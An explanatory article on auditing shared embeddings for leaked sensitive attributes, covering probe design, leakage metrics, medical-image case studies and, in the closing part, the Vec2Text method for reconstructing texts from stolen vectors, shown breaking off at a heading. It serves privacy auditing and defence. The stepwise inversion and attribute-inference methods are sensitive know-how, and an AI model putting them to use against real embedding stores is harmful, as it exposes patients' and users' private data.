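# Auditing reusable embeddings for hidden sensitive information

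## Why embeddings are reused and what an audit has to answer

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a machine-learning model, called the encoder, produces for one input, such as a photograph, a paragraph, a voice recording or an X-ray. Inputs with similar content get similar lists, so software can search, sort and compare the inputs by doing arithmetic on the numbers. Organisations store embeddings, share them and build new products on them, often for purposes that the encoder's developers never considered. An embedding tends to hold more information than any one purpose needs. A hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays to help find collapsed lungs may unintentionally reveal each patient's sex and approximate age. An audit tries to find out what a set of embeddings contains beyond what its purpose requires, and whether anyone can responsibly call the set safe to reuse.

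### From one input to many uses

*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes an open Google encoder that turns text, images, audio, video or a mixture of them into 768 numbers. The model splits the input into small pieces (fragments of words, patches of an image, 40-millisecond slices of sound) and gives each piece its own vector, or list of numbers. A 24-layer neural network updates each vector using all the others. The model then averages them into one vector, converts that to 768 numbers and scales the result to length one.

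The numbers in an embedding get their meaning from training. One of the model's training objectives uses pairs that belong together, such as a search query and a passage that answers it, and favours weights that place their vectors closer together than those of unrelated items. None of the objectives penalises a vector for keeping the writer's dialect or the speaker's sex. It is hard to see how one could, because which information is unnecessary depends on the task, and the tasks are chosen after training.

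After training, developers often freeze the encoder's weights, and others use its embeddings to build models with much less data. *Simplified Transfer Learning for Chest Radiography Model Development* (Uddin and Sellergren, 2022) describes an encoder that Google Health trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays labelled only as normal or abnormal. Small classifiers trained on its embeddings then predicted visible findings, diagnoses such as tuberculosis, and outcomes such as hospitalisation. For tuberculosis, classifiers trained on the embeddings of just 45 images did no worse than radiologists, within a set margin, on images from elsewhere. The embeddings can also reduce the data anyone needs to predict something about the patient that the hospital would rather keep private.

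Text encoders have an even wider range of uses. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for testing them, covers more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages.

Sometimes researchers publish the embeddings themselves. *Generalized Image Embeddings for the MIMIC Chest X-Ray dataset* (Sellergren, Kiraly and colleagues, 2023) provides vectors of 4,096 numbers for the images in a Boston hospital's collection of more than 370,000 chest X-rays. A researcher can train a classifier on them without specialised hardware. Each file includes the original image's identifier, which links the vector to the other information in the hospital's database. Only credentialed users who sign a data use agreement can open the files, so the release does not depend on the vectors being harmless.

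Companies often keep their embeddings in a vector database, which finds the stored vectors nearest to a query. Search engines work this way, as do chatbots that look up documents before answering. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) report experimental evidence against the assumption, which they describe as common in these systems, that embeddings inherently protect privacy because they keep a text's meaning and drop its wording. Security practitioners also recognize that embeddings carry risks. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists "vector and embedding weaknesses" among the 2026 categories.

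A third use is federated learning, in which several institutions train a model together without pooling their raw data. In *Embedding-Based Federated Data Sharing via Differentially Private Conditional VAEs* (2025), each participant runs the same frozen encoder on its own medical images and uses the resulting vectors from then on. In *Foundation Models Meet Federated Learning*, participants send a statistical model of their embeddings, which is a step further removed from the raw data.

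### Who holds what

Three parties matter in all of these arrangements. The custodian releases the embeddings, the recipient builds models on them, and the attacker tries to infer a sensitive attribute, Z, that the custodian did not mean to disclose. The permitted task is the prediction for which the custodian releases the embeddings, and its label is W.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes what each party has in a medical release. The custodian has the raw images, the labels for W and Z, and the encoder. An honest recipient gets the embeddings and the W labels for the records it will train on. The attacker gets the embeddings, the true value of Z for some of the released records, and W wherever the custodian releases it. It is realistic to assume the attacker knows some Z values, because a hospital that takes part in the project can look up which of its own patients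 had a chest tube. It can then train a classifier on its patients' embeddings and apply it to other hospitals' patients.

Attacking a text database can require less access. Elaasar and Lopes assume an attacker who holds stolen vectors and knows which encoder produced them, but has no access to the original texts or the encoder's internal workings. Anyone can pay to run a commercial encoder, so this attacker can feed it millions of sentences and collect as many matched pairs of text and vector as the attack needs.

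An attacker may also be a recipient who has signed an agreement but wants to use the embeddings for a second project. The custodian must choose which attributes to test before the release, while the attacker can choose later and use any methods that exist by then.

### Disclosure, unfairness and accidental cues

Audits often conflate three harms. The first is disclosure, where somebody learns a private fact about a person. The second is unfair prediction, where a recipient's classifier makes more mistakes for one group than for another. The third is reliance on an accidental cue, such as a scanner's mark in the corner of an image, that correlates with the diagnosis in the training data but may not elsewhere.

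A chest tube can cause both disclosure and reliance on a cue. Doctors insert one to drain air from around a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). An embedding that shows the tube discloses past treatment, even if nobody trains a diagnostic model on it. A pneumothorax classifier may also rely on the tube as a cue. Of the 19,237 X-rays from a New Zealand hospital described by He et al., 3,196 show a pneumothorax, 1,423 show a tube, and 1,253 show both. A classifier that predicted pneumothorax exactly when it detected a tube would be right on 89% of these images. But it would miss 61% of the pneumothoraces, all in patients without a tube, for whom a diagnosis would be most useful.

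A classifier built on an embedding can be unfair even if the embedding reveals nothing secret. A patient's age is usually in the record, so the recipient learns nothing new from an embedding that encodes it, but the recipient's classifier may still miss disease more often in one age group.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, tested whether such problems are correlated. They took frozen embeddings of chest X-rays from three encoders and, for each configuration, trained 200 small diagnostic classifiers, each on a random half of the patients. They then measured how easily a probe (a small classifier trained on frozen embeddings) could predict each patient's sex, race and age, how often the diagnostic classifiers labelled sick patients healthy, and how easily an attacker could tell whether a patient had been in a classifier's training half. Patients whose demographics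 were easier to predict were no more exposed to this attack. On CheXpert, the larger of the study's two tests of this link, all 72 associations were statistically equivalent to zero. On the other dataset, six runs failed the equivalence test, all concerning age, and in those runs the patients whose age was easier to predict were slightly less exposed.

When Askari and Golnari removed the linearly readable part of the demographic information, exposure stayed the same, but age-related gaps in missed disease shrank. The recipient's choice of classifier affected exposure far more. On one encoder's embeddings, the attack scored 0.694 against a simple classifier and 0.907 against a larger one trained for a long time, where 0.5 is random guessing. The two classifiers were about equally good at diagnosis.

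Disclosure alone involves more than one risk. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, compared five encoders for brain scans. The encoders ranked differently depending on whether the test was how easily an attacker could link scans of the same person or how easily a probe could predict sex. A custodian who picks an encoder because it scores low on one of these risks may therefore end up with one that scores high on the other.

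### Measuring leakage on ten patients

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether some embeddings reveal whether a patient smokes. The auditor trains a probe on patients whose smoking status is recorded and tests it on ten others, two of whom smoke. The probe scores each patient between 0 and 1. The smokers get 0.9 and 0.4. The non-smokers get 0.6, 0.35, 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05.

Accuracy is the share of correct answers. If scores above 0.5 count as "smoker", the probe identifies one of the two smokers and wrongly flags one non-smoker, so it gets eight out of ten right. Someone who answered "non-smoker" every time, without looking at the embeddings, would also get eight right. This baseline is called the majority-class rate, and readers need it to interpret an accuracy figure.

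Balanced accuracy removes that advantage by averaging the accuracy on each of the two groups. The probe correctly classifies 1/2 of the smokers and 7/8 of the others, so it scores 0.69, while the constant answer scores 0.5.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not use a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen smoker scores higher than a randomly chosen non-smoker, with ties counting as half. There are 2 × 8 = 16 such pairs here, and the smoker scores higher in 15 of them.

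| Measure | Always "non-smoker" | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.94 |

The probe ranks patients almost perfectly as measured by AUROC, even though its accuracy makes it look worthless. But ten patients are too few to draw a conclusion from. Random scores would do at least this well about 4% of the time (2 of the 45 possible pairs of ranks for the two smokers), so an auditor who tests 25 attributes should expect about one result this good by chance.

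The ten patients had to be new to the probe because, with 768 numbers per patient and only 500 patients, a probe can usually reproduce any labels on its own training data, even random ones. Auditors therefore score probes on held-out data. They also have to split the data by person, so that no patient has scans in both the training set and the held-out set. Bajar and colleagues split their brain scans this way and still predicted sex with a balanced accuracy between 0.68 and 0.95, depending on the encoder and the dataset.

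An audit's result also depends on the type of probe. A linear probe multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can also use combinations of the numbers. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and a person smokes exactly when the two are equal. Every linear probe then has an AUROC of 0.5, but a probe that multiplies the two numbers is right every time.

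If an embedding is statistically independent of Z, learning the embedding never changes the probability of any value of Z, so no probe or attacker using only the embedding can do better than guess. In a minimal example from He and colleagues, W and Z are two fair coins and the release is a single bit that records whether they differ. The bit is independent of Z, yet anyone who knows W can use it to work out Z with certainty. Recipients often know W, so auditors also need to look for conditional leakage, which is what an embedding reveals about Z beyond what W already does.

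### What success and failure prove

An attack that clearly beats guessing on properly held-out data proves that the embeddings carry information about Z, even if later attacks fail. A failed attack shows only that this attacker did not succeed with this training data and this type of classifier. The information may be absent, or it may be in a form that the attacker could not use.

Embeddings that pass one test for a hidden attribute can fail another by a wide margin. He and colleagues took embeddings of celebrity photographs and applied a standard formula that erases the linear traces of an attribute. A linear probe trained and scored on the same data used to fit the formula got an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which the formula guarantees on those data. On held-out faces, linear attackers reached 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks 0.86 to 0.90, averaged over 85 pairs of attributes and depending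 on the encoder. An auditor who stopped at the first test would have passed embeddings from which a routine attack could recover most of what the custodian wanted to hide.

Theorists avoid depending on particular attackers by reasoning about the best possible one. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the attacker that picks the most probable value of Z given each embedding. Nobody can build this attacker from a finite sample, because nobody knows the true probabilities. No real attack can be more accurate than this one, so a real attack's true accuracy gives only a lower limit on what is possible, while a safety claim needs an upper limit.

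An audit can therefore end in claims of very different strength. One sound attack is enough to show that embeddings leak information, and the amount it recovers is a minimum. Elaasar and Lopes recovered 47% of short health-related prompts exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, from the vectors of one OpenAI encoder. They limit that figure to one attack configuration, and a better attack might recover more.

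A report that says "we found none with these tests" is only as reliable as the tests. It should list the attributes, attackers and data used, and give some idea of how small a leak the tests could have caught. "Not significantly better than chance" is weak evidence that nothing leaks, because a small enough test set will nearly always produce that result. Askari and Golnari used a better criterion for their associations, setting a margin around zero and requiring the whole confidence interval to lie inside it. An auditor can do the same with the AUROC of an attack, though the result will apply only to the attackers listed.

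A claim that no user can extract more than a given amount of information covers even attackers that nobody has built yet. In their formal treatment of least privilege, Stadler and colleagues write one such claim as a ratio. For every attribute other than the permitted label, the best attacker's accuracy with the embedding is at most 2^γ times the accuracy of the best guess without it. The custodian would have to state γ. With γ = 0.1, the factor is about 1.07, so if 80% of patients do not smoke, an attacker could be right about smoking at most 86% of the time. For an attribute that half the patients have, the limit would be 54%. If the custodian has to estimate the limit from a sample, the estimate can be wrong, so the claim must also give the probability that the limit holds, and an upper limit stated with that probability is called a certificate.

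## Probing studies of what frozen embeddings reveal

Most of the evidence about what embeddings contain comes from probing, which takes little compute and doesn't require access to the encoder's weights. But researchers disagree about what probe scores mean, and a custodian who takes them at face value can overestimate or underestimate how much sensitive information the embeddings contain.

### An early demonstration

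Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, showed that an encoder trained for one narrow task can record much information that the task doesn't require. They trained seven neural networks, each to make one simple prediction. They then froze each network, treated the output of its last hidden layer as the embedding, and trained a second network to predict from the embedding an attribute that was not used to train the first.

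| Data | Encoder's task | Attribute probed | Most common answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | Whether a mortality index is above zero | Age, in 9 bands | 16.0% | 32.5% |
| Faces (UTKFace) | Gender | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Faces (FaceScrub) | Gender | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Scenes | Indoor or outdoor | Which of 365 kinds of place | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| Tweets | Author's age | Which of 151 authors | 6.9% | 38.5% |
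| Yelp reviews | Rating | Which of 137 authors | 15.9% | 33.1% |
| Heads cropped from photographs | Identity | Whether two heads come from one photograph | 68.5% | 88.0% |

Some of this could be imputation, meaning inference from the permitted label alone. A person's identity determines the gender label, for instance. But there are only two gender labels, so knowing the label can at most double the success rate of guessing identity, from 1.4% to 2.8%, whereas the probe reached 33.7%.

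The race result barely depended on which races the encoder was trained on. Song and Shmatikov trained four more gender classifiers, each on faces of a single race, and still predicted race correctly from their embeddings 60.8% to 62.0% of the time. They suspect that telling men from women requires general facial features that also distinguish races and individuals.

The test images and texts were not in the probes' training data, but the identity tests had to use people who were. The identity rows therefore describe an attacker who already has labelled samples from the same people and wants to recognise them in new material.

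Song and Shmatikov also briefly tested adversarial debiasing, which trains a second network to predict the attribute and trains the encoder to make that prediction fail. On the UTKFace photographs, this cut race prediction from 62.2% to 53.3%, but it rose back to 59.4% when the attacker first learned to convert the protected embeddings into approximations of unprotected ones. On tweets, author identification fell only from 38.5% to 34.3%, while the encoder's accuracy at its own task fell from 76.2% to 58.0%. These attacks recovered much more than an earlier team's had against the same defence. Song and Shmatikov note that the earlier team used logistic regression, a linear probe, whereas their own attack used a network as strong as the training adversary.

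### The steps of a probe audit

An auditor should write down the attributes to test before seeing any scores, and then check where the labels come from. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) used tweets labelled by software that inferred each author's race from their words and location. A probe on text embeddings can do well on such labels partly by reproducing the software's rule.

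The data split should match the attacker the custodian fears. Splitting by person tests whether a probe works on people who weren't in its training data. Holding out whole hospitals tests whether staff at one hospital could train a probe on their own patients that also works on patients at another.

The auditor then trains a linear probe and several nonlinear ones, picks the one that does best on a validation set, and scores only that one on the test set. This can take many training runs. For each result in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues trained 50 neural networks of different sizes and kept the one that did best on validation data.

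A probe's score means little without controls. The simplest is the majority-class rate, which is the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. A second control predicts Z from the permitted label W alone, which shows how much of the leak is imputation from W. To check the train-test split, the auditor gives each person a random label, applies it to all of that person's images, and repeats the test. If the probe scores above chance on these labels, some people are probably in both the training and test sets.

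Finally, the auditor needs a confidence interval for the probe's accuracy. Suppose half the patients have the attribute and a probe correctly classifies 53% of 1,000 held-out patients. The 95% interval runs from about 50% to 56%, so the result is compatible with no leak or a modest one. With the same accuracy on 10,000 patients, the interval would be about 52% to 54%, and the leak would be clear. These figures assume one image per patient. Ten images of the same patient are not ten independent tests, so an auditor with repeated images should compute the interval by resampling patients.

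### Control tasks and description length

The argument over what probe accuracy means began in research on whether text encoders learn grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on vectors from ELMo, an encoder that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. A linear probe identified parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) with 97.2% accuracy, and a small neural network got 97.3%. These results could mean either that ELMo had organised words by grammar or that the probes had memorised which words are usually nouns.

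Hewitt and Liang built a control task to measure how well a probe can memorise. They gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The neural probe was 92.8% accurate and the linear probe 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Selectivity was 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the neural one, so the neural probe's high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the neural probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task.

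In a privacy audit, the auditor can assign random labels to sources such as hospitals instead of to words. Suppose the embeddings come from 20 hospitals, each with its own random label. If a probe predicts that label for new patients at the same hospitals, it can recognise the hospitals. A good score for insurance status might then reflect only which hospitals treat more insured patients, in which case an attacker could not rely on the probe at other hospitals.

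Control task scores can be hard to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its score on the real task. This small gap made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the researchers' other tests suggested the opposite. They then questioned the assumption that a probe's success on a random task comes entirely from the probe. Embeddings record each word's identity, which also helps a probe predict random tags.

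Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of effort. Suppose, for example, that a sender has 1,000 patients' embeddings and their yes-or-no labels, and a receiver has only the embeddings. If half the labels are "yes", sending them without using the embeddings takes 1,000 bits. In their online code, the sender transmits the first batch of labels at one bit per label. Both sides then train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to compress the next one, retraining after each batch on everything sent so far. If the probe gives the true label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions take almost no bits and confident mistakes take many.

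Suppose the first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode. With encoder A, a probe trained on those labels gives each of the next 100 true labels a probability of 0.7, so encoding them takes 51 bits. After retraining on all 200 labels, the probe gives each of the remaining 800 a probability of 0.9, which adds 122 bits for a total of 273. With encoder B, the probability is still 0.5 after training on 100 labels and only 0.6 after 200, for a total of 790 bits. Probes trained on all 1,000 patients might be equally accurate for both encoders, but an attacker with only 100 labelled patients would get something useful from A and nothing from B.

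Voita and Titov's probe on ELMo's lowest layer predicted real part-of-speech tags with 93.7% accuracy and random tags with 96.3%, so accuracy was higher on the meaningless task. The online code was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits). Accuracy ranked the two tasks incorrectly in eight of the ten probe designs they tried, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten.

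They also replaced all of ELMo's weights above the lowest layer with random ones. In a separate part-of-speech test, a probe on this untrained encoder was 95.7% accurate, compared with 97.8% on the trained one, though its code was about 50% longer. This comparison shows what training added. It is less reassuring to a custodian, because an attribute that passes through an untrained encoder is just as exposed as one that an encoder learned to pick out.

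*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) uses the online code to assess embeddings from encoders trained to hide demographic information. A long code means that an attacker needs labelled data from more people, but it should not count as protection because a large hospital has plenty of such data.

### Information present and information usable

Pimentel and colleagues rejected the idea that a good probe should be simple. They start from mutual information, the average number of bits by which seeing an embedding E reduces uncertainty about an attribute Z. Nobody can compute it exactly from a sample, but any probe gives a lower limit:

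I(Z; E) ≥ H(Z) − H_q(Z | E)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the attribute before seeing the embedding, which is 1 bit for an evenly split yes-or-no attribute. H_q(Z | E) is the probe's average loss per label, again −log₂ p, on new people. If the attribute is evenly split and the probe's loss is 0.4 bits per label, the embeddings leak at least 0.6 bits, up to sampling error. This lower bound differs from the true leakage only because the probe's probabilities differ from the correct ones, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complicated it is. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an embedding encodes a property or the probe has just learned the task, but in these terms there is no difference.

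If no two inputs ever get exactly the same embeddings, then someone could in principle work back from the embeddings to the input, so the embeddings must contain all the information in the input. Pimentel and colleagues prove this for BERT, another text encoder, assuming that its vectors never coincide. They consider this assumption mild because two long lists of real numbers almost never match exactly, and they set aside computer rounding. If they are right, asking whether embeddings contain an attribute is often pointless, because they contain it whenever the input did, but encoders still differ in how easy the attribute is to extract.

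Their experiments compared BERT with fastText, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT's vectors hold at least as much information about parts of speech, because they identify the word and also reflect its context. But in Turkish, the best probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty per word with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText, and BERT did better in just five of eleven languages. Even after a search over 50 networks, a probe can miss information that should be there, at least with the tens of thousands of training words available in Turkish.

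*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), by Xu and colleagues, offers a way to describe this gap. An intercepted military message may have high mutual information with the enemy's plans even when it is encrypted, but that is no use to anyone who cannot decrypt it. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family V of predictors that the observer is able to use. As *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) restates the definition, usable information is

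I_V(E → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | E)

The first term is the lowest average loss per label that any predictor in V can achieve without the embedding, and the second is the lowest with the embedding. When V contains every possible function, the usable information equals ordinary mutual information. In the earlier example, where a person smokes exactly when the embedding's two numbers are equal, the usable information about smoking is zero bits for linear probes and one bit for probes that can multiply the numbers.

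Usable information also has a conditional version, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes as the information usable beyond what another variable already provides. If that variable is the permitted label W, this is the conditional leakage available to a particular class of attacker.

The two camps mostly answer different questions. Someone who wants to know how an encoder organises its data has reason to prefer a selective probe. A custodian worried about disclosure should use the strongest probe available, because an attacker is free to use one that memorises. The custodian should also say which probes the result covers, as in "0.02 bits to linear probes and 0.3 bits to neural networks of this size". The comparison with encryption is limited, because breaking a cipher without its key can be infeasible for everyone, whereas an attacker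 facing ordinary embeddings can often train a bigger network on data from more people.

### Features that vary with the attribute

A probe can also succeed by using other features that correlate with Z. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can do this even when doing so doesn't improve its accuracy.

Their proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary between two groups as far as possible from the nearest training example. (Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if the groups are separable and training goes on long enough.) Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one recording Z and the other W, and the training set has four people:

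| Person | Number recording Z | Number recording W | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Ben | −1 | −1 | No |
| Cara | 3 | −1 | Yes |
| Dev | −3 | 1 | No |

The sign of the Z number always matches the person's Z label, so a probe could use that number alone. Its boundary would then be 1 unit from the closest people, Ana and Ben. A probe that adds the Z and W numbers also classifies all four people correctly, and its boundary is 1.41 units from each of them. The max-margin probe therefore gives the two numbers equal weight. It misclassifies a new person with a Z number of 0.5 and a W number of −1, because their Z label is "yes" but the sum is negative. Kumar and colleagues show that a probe will always use W's features if those features separate the Z groups among the people nearest the boundary of a probe that uses only Z's features.

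They also probed for attributes that should have been missing from the embeddings. For one task, deciding whether two sentences contradict each other, they probed for whether the second sentence contained a negation such as "nobody" or "never". They trained the encoder only on examples without negations, so that it had no reason to represent them. When negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the probe's data, the probe was right about 50% of the time. Its accuracy rose as they increased the correlation, although the encoder stayed the same. If an embedding reveals an attribute W perfectly, and W matches a sensitive attribute Z for 80% of people, a probe for Z can be right 80% of the time even if the embedding contains no other trace of Z.

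Part of the evidence that the embeddings lacked negation is that a linear probe failed to find it, and a stronger probe might have found some trace. Even so, a high probe score does not show that the embeddings encode negation, because the increase in the score came entirely from changing the correlation in the probe's data.

An auditor can check for this by probing only among people with the same W. Kumar and colleagues train such a probe for comparison, then test the ordinary probe on the minority of cases where W and Z disagree. If the comparison probe classifies about 90% of those cases correctly and the ordinary one about 60%, the ordinary probe is relying heavily on W. An attacker who infers Z through W has still inferred it, but if the custodian is releasing W anyway, changing the embeddings would not remove that part of the leak.

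### Sex, age and race in tissue slides

In medicine, diagnosis is a likely source of this kind of confusion, because many diseases are more common in one sex or at certain ages. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, had enough data to test for it, with 1.3 million images of stained tissue from 25 organs and 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. A frozen encoder turned each small tile of an image into 384 numbers. The classifier trained on these numbers was a larger probe than most, because it also learned which tiles in a case to weigh most heavily.

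For attributes with more than two categories, Chen and colleagues computed an AUROC for each category against all the others and averaged the results. They excluded organs such as the prostate, ovary and breast from the sex tests.

| | Sex | Age group | Self-reported race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organs tested | 19 | 25 | 25 |
| Mean AUROC | 0.828 | 0.733 | 0.662 |
| Highest | 0.970 (stomach) | 0.882 (breast) | 0.793 (skin) |
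| Lowest (pancreas) | 0.594 | 0.545 | 0.526 |
| Change with groups balanced in training | −0.006 | −0.007 | −0.018 |
| Change when comparing only similar diagnoses | −0.010 | −0.022 | −0.012 |

Diagnosis carries information about age. Chen and colleagues clustered cases by the wording of their diagnoses, and people aged 20 to 34 made up 30% of the breast cases grouped around fibroadenoma, a benign lump, but only 10% of breast cases overall. Yet when they measured the AUROC within each cluster, it fell only from 0.882 to 0.874 for age in breast tissue. Diagnosis measured this way explains little of the result, though the clusters are coarse and cannot capture differences in disease severity, medical history or the reasons for a biopsy.

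They also trained the classifier on groups of cases with similar diagnoses, each containing one case from each demographic category. Mean AUROC for sex was 0.697, compared with 0.822 for ordinary balanced training. Nearly all of the drop came from the change in training method, since AUROC was still only 0.702 when they formed the groups without regard to diagnosis. The embeddings were the same throughout, so an auditor who had tried only the grouped method would have reported a much smaller leak.

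For sex and race, no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. For age, Chen and colleagues split by case, because a patient's age group can change between visits. A patient with several cases could therefore appear in both sets, which may have raised the age scores somewhat. This seems unlikely to explain much of the result, because there were only about 1.3 cases per patient.

All the patients came from one health system with centralised staining and scanning. This makes it less likely that the classifiers were identifying groups of patients by the laboratory that handled their tissue. It also means nobody has shown that the classifiers would work on another hospital's slides. For radiology, Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers predicted self-reported race from images in outside patient groups.

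### Hospital signatures

Differences in laboratories' stains, scanners and procedures leave visible traces in tissue images. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured these traces in ten pathology encoders. They used 2,000 small tissue patches from five cancer types and five medical centres in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. A linear probe on the embeddings from one encoder, Phikon-v2, predicted the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 25% for always choosing the most common centre. The same kind of probe predicted the cancer type with 83% accuracy.

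Each slide contributed ten patches. Patches from the same slide look alike, so if they fell on both sides of a split, a probe could predict the centre correctly from features specific to the slide. An auditor repeating the test should keep all patches from each slide, and preferably from each patient, on one side of the split. The auditor cannot hold out a whole centre, because a probe cannot predict a centre that is absent from its training data.

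De Jong and colleagues also calculated a robustness index. For every patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings and counted how many shared its cancer type and how many came from its centre. They then added up each count over all patches and divided the first total by the second. If on average 30 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the centre, the index is 0.75. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Virchow2, at 1.2, was the only encoder to score above 1.

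An encoder with a good index can still reveal the centre. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the centre was predictable with 93% to 99% accuracy for nine of the ten encoders. The exception was SRA, an older model, at 69%, so Virchow2 leaked the centre too. The index describes which similarities dominate among neighbours, but a linear probe can also detect weaker signals.

Later tests covered more encoders and hospitals. Kömen and colleagues, whose results *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also summarises, tested 20 encoders and found none fully robust, though encoders with more training data tended to do better. Standardising stain colours and then correcting the embeddings for differences between hospitals did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres. The PathoROB benchmark covers 34 medical centres, and *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses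 it to evaluate ten encoders. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) measured how tightly slides from each centre cluster together and found that this tracked the robustness index.

These scores don't establish whether a diagnostic classifier built on the embeddings relies on the hospital signature, because a classifier can ignore information that a probe can read. De Jong and colleagues therefore examined the predictions of a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours. When it confused breast with colon cancer, they checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre made no difference, a fifth of them should have come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. This is good evidence that this type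 of classifier relies on the signature, but establishing reliance for other types takes the kind of intervention study described later.

Probing also cannot detect attributes that nobody tested for. A custodian who checked pathology embeddings for sex, age and race could find every score acceptable and still release vectors that identify the hospital almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues note that the hospitals contributing to The Cancer Genome Atlas differ in their patients' demographics, so knowing the hospital can improve a guess about race.

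## Attack studies on reconstruction, identity and membership

Suppose a hospital plans to share embeddings of its clinical notes, and an auditor probes them for sex, age and smoking status. An attacker who can rebuild the notes gets all three, along with the patient's name, a relative's illness and anything else the doctor wrote down. An inexact reconstruction can be enough. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) describes attacks that turn stolen face embeddings into images good enough to pass the face-recognition system's identity check.

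### Rebuilding a text from its embedding

Trying every possible text until one produces the stolen vector would take far too long. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced a method called Vec2Text that starts from a guess and improves it:

1. The attacker embeds millions of public texts and trains a language model to write a text when given its vector.
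2. Given the stolen vector, this model writes a first guess.
3. The attacker embeds the guess and compares the two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction.
4. A second model, the corrector, writes a new guess, and the attacker returns to step 3.

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), which reproduces the method, lists the corrector's inputs as the stolen vector, the guessed text, its vector, and the difference between the two vectors.

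In one example, the hidden text gave a German glass artist's date and place of birth. The first guess had the right name but the wrong date and town, and its vector had a similarity of 0.85 to the hidden text's vector. The fourth guess matched the text exactly and scored 1.00. Different texts rarely have the same vector, so an attacker can also use a perfect score to confirm that a guess is right. Someone who uses a probe to predict whether a patient smokes cannot confirm the prediction this way.

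Vec2Text recovered 92% of texts exactly under favourable conditions. The encoder was GTR-base, an open model, and the texts were Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens (words or fragments of words). The attacker trained on 5 million passages from the same source, then ran 50 rounds of correction, keeping several candidate texts in each round. With one candidate per round, the rate was 41%, and without corrections it was at most 1%.

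The attack was less exact on other encoders and longer texts. Morris and colleagues recovered 61% of 32-token web passages exactly from OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings. For passages averaging 81 tokens, they recovered only 8% exactly but still got most of the words. They tested nothing longer than 128 tokens, although many encoders accept thousands.

An attack that recovers only part of a text can still expose names. Morris and colleagues also attacked 32-token extracts from hospital notes in which earlier researchers had replaced the removed names with invented ones. They recovered only 26% of the extracts exactly but 89% of the full names, using a model trained on Wikipedia rather than medical text.

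Elaasar and Lopes retrained Vec2Text for newer encoders and used at most five rounds of correction. They exactly recovered 47% of health-related prompts from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, as mentioned earlier, compared with 32% from Mistral's encoder and 15% from GTR-base, so the newer commercial encoders were easier to attack. All the texts were 60 to 80 characters long. The OpenAI rate was lower for general instructions (24.5%) and code snippets (9.8%). The health prompts often use stock openings that a language model can easily guess, such as asking for the symptoms of something. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack with shuffled vectors, which would have shown how much of the recovery came from guessable phrasing.

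### Attacks that need less data and access

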